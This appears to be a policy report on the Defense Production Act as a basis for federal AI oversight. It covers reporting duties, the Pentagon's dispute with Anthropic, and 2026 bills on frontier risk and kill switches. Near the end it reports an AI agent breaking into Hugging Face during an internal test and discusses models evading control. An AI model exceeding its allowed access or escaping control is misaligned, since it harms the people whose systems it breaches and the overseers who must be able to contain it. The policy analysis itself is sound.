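Another clause could weaken oversight by letting agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies obtained through priorities and allocations. The act already lets a president designate almost anything as a critical technology, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant". An agency that wanted an AI model quickly could try to waive its own rules on testing it. It could not waive a statute, and a court might read "relevant" to cover only purchasing rules, but the bill sets no such limit.

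The bill, however, would require anything an agency buys with money appropriated under the act to be commercially available off the shelf, unless no such product met the agency's needs or another was more cost-effective or practicable to buy. An agency buying a chatbot with this money would therefore start with the version other customers use, including its safeguards. The rule would not cover the Pentagon's ordinary contracts, such as the one it had with Anthropic.

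### Three ways to lose the authority

Oversight based on the act can fail if Congress lets the act lapse, a president revokes the order that uses it, or a court narrows what the act allows. These events differ in how often they happen and how hard they are to undo.

A lapse is the easiest loss of authority to undo. Congress has ended every lapse by renewing the act, which restores section 705 for any agency that wants to use it. But a lapse comes on a known date, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could plan a training run around it. A lapse also suspends the government's coercive powers along with its power to ask questions. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic would have been much weaker in October 2025, when the act had lapsed, which is one reason to value a sunset clause. Critics of the act also value the deadline because it regularly forces Congress to decide whether to change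 the law, though the September extension shows that Congress can extend the act while deciding very little.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order has disrupted AI reporting far more than the act's 2025 lapse. The lapse alone would have interrupted the reporting duty for six weeks, but the revocation had kept it out of force for almost 23 months by early December 2026. The act remained available for nearly all of that time, and no official used it to make developers report on their models. A future president could restore the duty as quickly as Trump ended it, though companies that had seen two reversals might be slow to hire the staff and keep the records that good reporting requires.

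A court ruling that narrowed the act would last longest. No judge has decided whether section 705 covers questions about the dangers of AI. A lawsuit is more likely to come from a company fighting a rated order, as Anthropic would have done, than from one that only has to report. A judge might side with that company by holding that national defense does not include the terms on which a firm sells software, or that Congress did not clearly bring AI within the act. Sections 101 and 705 rely on the same definition of national defense, so an aggressive use of Title I by the Pentagon could lead to a ruling that also ends Commerce's reporting power, which only Congress or a higher court could restore.

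Renewals affect that risk because, when Congress reenacts a law knowing how officials interpret it, judges sometimes treat the reenactment as approval of that interpretation. A one-line date change in a spending bill is weak evidence of approval. A vote on H.R. 7688, which has clauses on Title I and emerging technology, would be much stronger evidence for or against using the act to oversee AI.

The 53 renewals are good evidence that the act will still exist in ten years, but much weaker evidence that any one use of it will last. Congress dropped four of the original seven titles in 1953, FEMA's control of mask exports lasted from 2020 into 2021, and Biden's AI reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. The uses that have lasted are rated orders, which the Pentagon needs every day, and BIS's industry surveys, which have continued under seven presidents since 1986. Career staff run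 both under standing regulations, and other agencies keep asking for the results.

BIS sought that kind of footing for AI reporting when it proposed adding the duty to its survey regulations. A direct instruction from Congress, like the one behind the 2022 microelectronics survey, would be stronger. If Congress ordered a recurring survey of frontier developers, a president could not revoke it, and only the sunset date or a court could stop it.

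## Does defense mobilization law turn oversight toward military use?

If Congress ordered BIS to survey frontier developers every year, a president could not easily cancel the survey, but it would still be a defense survey. Officials who must justify AI oversight as national defense may care more about whether the armed forces can use a model than about the harm it could do to everyone else. They may also use the same law to force models into military use, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude.

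The best-known critics of Biden's reporting duty, Mehra, the National Taxpayers Union and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, all complained that it had too little to do with defense. Objections to military use have come more from people who build AI. In 2018 Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) mentions objections like theirs as one reason small AI companies may avoid government work. Anthropic's objection in 2026 was narrower, because Amodei wanted to supply the military and refused only two uses. Google's employees were not arguing about the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic was resisting one threat to use it, so the wider case against basing oversight on the act has to rest on the act's record.

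### The uses compared

| Use | Stated purpose | Who ran it | What the company had to do | Who saw the information | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip surveys, 2022–24 | Find weak points in chip supply | BIS | Answer a questionnaire | BIS; the public saw totals | No |
| Rated orders | Deliver defense goods on time | Mostly the Pentagon, under Commerce's rules | Accept the order and fill it first | The buyer, and Commerce on request | No |
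| Pandemic orders, 2020–21 | Get vaccines, ventilators and masks to Americans | Mostly Health and Human Services and FEMA | Fill federal orders first; hold some exports | The agencies involved | Only exports of some medical supplies |
| AI reporting duty, 2023–25 | Ensure "safe, reliable, and effective AI" | BIS | Report training, security and test results | BIS; other recipients unknown | No |
| Threat to Anthropic, 2026 | Use Claude for all lawful purposes | The Pentagon | Supply Claude without two limits | No reporting involved | No; it would have compelled supply |
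| Voluntary checks, 2026 (outside the act) | Find dangerous hacking abilities | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing, unless it volunteered | Officials, under a secret framework | Not by itself |

None of these uses, whether military or part of the civilian pandemic response, let officials stop a company from releasing a product to Americans. This limit therefore comes from the act's focus on production rather than from military involvement.

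The Pentagon's role varies. It places most rated orders and made the threat against Anthropic, but BIS, a civilian agency, ran the AI reporting requirement. Even for the voluntary checks, where Trump did not invoke the act, he let the NSA, a Pentagon agency, decide which models qualify.

### Military reasons for safety questions

Three of the four reasons BIS gave for asking about safety in its 2024 reporting rule treated models as something the armed forces would use. In another line of the draft, quoted by MeriTalk, BIS argued that American defense companies would have to adopt the models "to remain internationally competitive", which is a reason to speed up adoption and has little to do with danger. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's emphasis also changed, from companies handing over safety data for the department to review, as she described it in January 2024, to a rule that would help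 "bolster our national defense", as she said in September.

Fear of lawsuits pushes officials in the same direction. Baker lists six challenges he expects if the government uses the act in new ways or on AI companies outside the traditional defense industry. The first is that officials are using it for something other than national defense. The others are that they have not followed the statute or regulations, that they have violated the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, and that the power has lapsed through disuse. A government lawyer who expects the first challenge will prefer reasons that a judge is unlikely to question, and a missile that malfunctions is a safer example to cite than a chatbot that harms a customer.

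But a defense reason can be non-military. Bullock and colleagues cite guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee that lets officials use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. They add that, if the literature on AI risk is right, frontier models may soon pose dangers in all four categories. They also note that a White House council listed "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies that could matter to national security in 2022. By similar reasoning, BIS could have justified its questions about biological weapons by citing the risk of an epidemic, and its questions about hacking by citing the risk of a blackout. The act did not require BIS to put military supply first, and BIS probably did so because that argument was the easiest to defend.

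The act's definition of national defense rules out some questions. BIS would struggle to find any defense reason, military or civilian, for asking whether a model helps scammers or manipulates lonely users. It is harder to see how the definition affects oversight of the dangers it does cover, since BIS would have listed much the same red-team topics for civilian reasons.

### Officials who work on supply

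BIS staff know more about supply chains and export controls than about testing AI models. The Defense Production Act Committee has similar expertise. Baker counted 17 member departments and agencies in 2021, with the head of FEMA as chair, and noted that the committee's annual reports dealt largely with the Pentagon's use of the act. For AI, he proposed bringing in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the technology staff of the National Security Council.

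The House Financial Services Committee, which mainly oversees banks and markets, approved the 2026 renewal bill. The bill's clauses on emerging technology and on buying critical technologies do not address whether a model is safe to release. Although the committee is not a military one, it treated AI mainly as something the country needs more of.

A president could also move oversight to the military directly by amending Executive Order 13603 to have the Pentagon question AI developers and keep the answers, though no president has done this.

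### What the public cannot see

BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Baker could not tell whether the bureau's published list of industry studies was complete, because the bureau could keep a whole study secret. Section 708 calls for public meetings under voluntary agreements, but by April 2021, during the pandemic, the FEMA administrator had been using an exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

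There is a good case for keeping some of this information secret. A red-team report that explains how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. BIS may also have kept quiet about its 2024 AI survey to protect respondents' confidentiality. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and with so few respondents even an average could reveal information about one of them.

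Section 705 does not require BIS to publish a safe version of what it learns. If the bureau passed developers' answers to a weapons program, the public would probably never find out, though the secrecy would not itself turn oversight toward military use.

### Remedies that produce more

The act's remedies most strongly support the worry about military use. Bullock and colleagues observe that even in the pandemic, officials used priority orders "to stimulate, rather than to prevent or regulate" production.

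In April 2020, Trump invoked the act to press meatpacking companies to stay open as COVID-19 spread among their workers. Baker is not sure that the act kept the plants open, but he thinks the episode raised a serious question about whether an order under the act can override health and safety rules. When Congress wants a law to override others, it usually writes that the law applies "notwithstanding any other law", and the act lacks those words. Baker could still imagine an administration claiming the power in an emergency, and he wanted Congress to settle the matter.

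The same question would arise if a law required a developer to test a model before releasing it and the Pentagon placed a rated order for that model before the tests were done. The better reading is that the developer would have to finish the tests first. But a company that refused the order would risk prosecution until a judge agreed.

Bullock and colleagues suggest a way to use Title I for safety instead. Commerce could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met licensing requirements, or order other developers to prioritize different work over potentially dangerous models. Allocating chips fits Commerce's rules better than banning a training run would, because it responds to a shortage of something the government may allocate. But it would lose that justification once chips became plentiful. Bullock and colleagues call the approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely.

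Title III allows a milder form of oversight, since the government can attach safety conditions to money it offers. According to Bullock and colleagues, the Pentagon usually awards these funds through technology investment agreements, which typically give it close oversight of the project. The Pentagon would therefore enforce the safety conditions on a developer that took the money.

### The customer as overseer

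A military customer can be a demanding overseer. The Pentagon tests models before approving them, wants them to resist tampering, and is worse off if an enemy steals their weights. Its interests in reliability and security largely match the public's.

The government's interests as overseer and as customer conflict when a safety measure limits what the customer can do. The two limits in Anthropic's contract restricted the Pentagon's own conduct, and the Pentagon itself threatened to use the law to remove them. BIS had no such conflict when it questioned developers in 2024, because it was not trying to buy their models.

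Liability makes the conflict worse, because a company could bear much of the legal risk of uses the government forced on it. Baker reads section 707 as protecting a company that breaks a private contract to fill a government order, but not one whose product injures somebody. On that reading, if the government had forced Anthropic to supply Claude for uses the company considered unsafe, people harmed by Claude could still have sued the company. The Supreme Court's Agent Orange decision suggests that the company could not have counted on the government to reimburse it.

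But the conflict can arise without the Defense Production Act, since Hegseth punished Anthropic under procurement law. Any agency that buys AI has a reason to resist the supplier's restrictions. Title I of the act also lets the government compel the sale.

### The case for the act

Baker wrote before Biden's order, when almost nobody had considered using the act for AI. He wanted Congress to update it so that the government could "regulate and mobilize AI for national security purposes". He wanted to reserve the allocation power for emergencies, such as a war or a sudden AI advance by another country. Section 705 was already available, and he thought officials could use it to follow AI research and predict "pending breakout moments". He preferred to settle the act's limits through debate and amendment before a crisis, because officials tend to overreach during one and court cases take time.

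Baker's report lists 12 problems to fix, including hiring, pricing, liability, the position of universities and the scope of the allocation power. None is about testing a model for danger or delaying its release. Baker recognized that AI is "a universal capacity" and not a weapon, but his plan still aims mostly at supply and at competition with other countries. He makes a good case for using the act to find out what developers are building, but writes much less about how to make them build it safely.

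Civilian agencies have used the act extensively. Baker cites a government report that lists priority orders for hurricane and flood work, the 2009 H1N1 flu, New Orleans's storm defenses, a weather satellite program and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center. He writes that the Trump administration used the act 18 times in the second half of 2020 to get raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. These examples show that a defense statute can serve civilian purposes, but they don't prove that it suits safety regulation, since in nearly all of them officials wanted something delivered sooner.

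Defenders can also point to expertise. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires people with security clearances, who mostly work for defense, energy and intelligence agencies. BIS has handled company secrets for decades. Baker was less confident that the government protects them well, and after a series of successful cyberattacks on federal systems, he suggested that Congress or the president set security standards for data that agencies collect under the act. Such standards would be very important for red-team results, which a hostile government would want to steal.

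The best argument for the act is that it was available. Biden could make developers report in 2024 because Congress had passed section 705 decades earlier, and Congress has been slow to pass anything newer. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A critic worried about military use therefore has to compare the act with having no compulsory federal oversight, at least for a while.

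The lack of other laws is a much better argument for using the Defense Production Act to question developers than for using it to give them orders. A reporting duty gave officials information they otherwise lacked, and a developer could comply without changing its model. If an administration used a rated order to obtain a model without its safety limits, the lack of other laws would be a reason for more caution, because nothing else would restrain the result.

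### Evidence that could settle it

BIS has not said publicly who received the answers to its January 2024 survey, though a list of recipients would be the most useful evidence on this question. If BIS sent red-team results to officials who defend hospitals, power grids and laboratories, the act would have served public safety despite its military wording. The critics would be right if BIS sent the results to the Pentagon's buyers as a guide to the most capable models.

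It would also help to know what officials did after any bad result. They might have warned the developer, told other agencies to prepare, or proposed spending on defenses. They might also have treated a model good at hacking as something to buy. The reporting duty ended so soon that officials may never have had to choose among these responses.

Congress could learn most of this without seeing any company's secrets. It could ask BIS which agencies received answers, what each transfer was for, and how often officials contacted a developer about a danger. It could also require the same record for any future survey.

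The Anthropic dispute is the one clear case in which military use conflicted with a developer's safety limits and officials turned to the act. Hegseth chose military use, but he had opposed those limits before he mentioned the act, and a different secretary might have accepted them. The episode is therefore better evidence about the powers the act gives officials who already want military use than about whether the act makes them want it. Those officials can use Title I, which provides for orders and criminal penalties, whereas officials who want safer models have section 705, which can require answers but not changes.

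### Bills that would give oversight its own authority

Several bills in Congress would base oversight on the danger of AI itself. The most detailed is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number BIS chose in 2024. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model evading control. Officials would not have to connect these risks to national defense.

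A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the day of release. It would report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a risk framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
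- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the Defense Production Act lacks. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Developers could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

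#### How far the bill would escape the same problems

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets and security details, and it would exempt the verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act. But unlike section 705, it would require developers to publish a redacted version and explain the redactions. The Secretary would also have to publish final stop orders and tell Congress about any order within three days.

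The bill's oversight would also be harder for a president to end. The bill has no expiry date, and its main duties would come from the statute, so revoking an executive order would not end them. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be $1 million a day, so a developer that withheld a required report for 90 days could owe $90 million. The maximum fine for refusing a demand under section 705 is $10,000. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue, and they have no stake in buying models for the armed forces.

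An unwilling administration could still delay parts of the system. The largest developers would not need a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one. State officials would opt in through regulations that the Under Secretary is allowed but not required to write.

The bill would do least about military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the Pentagon used a model in a lawful strike that killed 60 civilians, the audits and stop orders would not cover that danger. A developer could also delay its public report on a model that it supplied in confidence for national security, as long as it gave the report to the Under Secretary. The bill would not support Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

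The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent Commerce from using an allocation order, the act's most plausible means of stopping a dangerous model, for that purpose. It might also have blocked June's export controls if officials had imposed them on that ground. But the Pentagon could still use a rated order to obtain a dangerous model from Anthropic, because an order to supply a model does not restrict it.

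The bill would also remove some existing oversight. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the aim as a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Biden's reporting requirement had not displaced any state law.

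#### Shutdown orders and bans

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

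The bill addresses a narrower danger than the FRONTIER Act. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that its trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from other users in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests.

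Those limits might have excluded an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. An agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a breach that began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it covers internal use and treats any loss of control as a reportable incident.

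Homeland Security is a civilian department, and the bill would give it no role in buying models for the armed forces. Broadband Breakfast's account describes reports to the department but doesn't mention a duty to publish them or an expiry date for the law.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban would need no defense justification, but officials would have to decide which systems have the listed traits, which is harder than counting the operations in a training run.

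Other bills are narrower. Moran's draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, which comes close to giving Biden's reporting duty its own statute. A bill by Obernolte, covered in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law.

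#### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pushed in August for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan's office published a revised summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but by late November the sponsors had not released matching bill text.

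The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and he is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed before then will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control.
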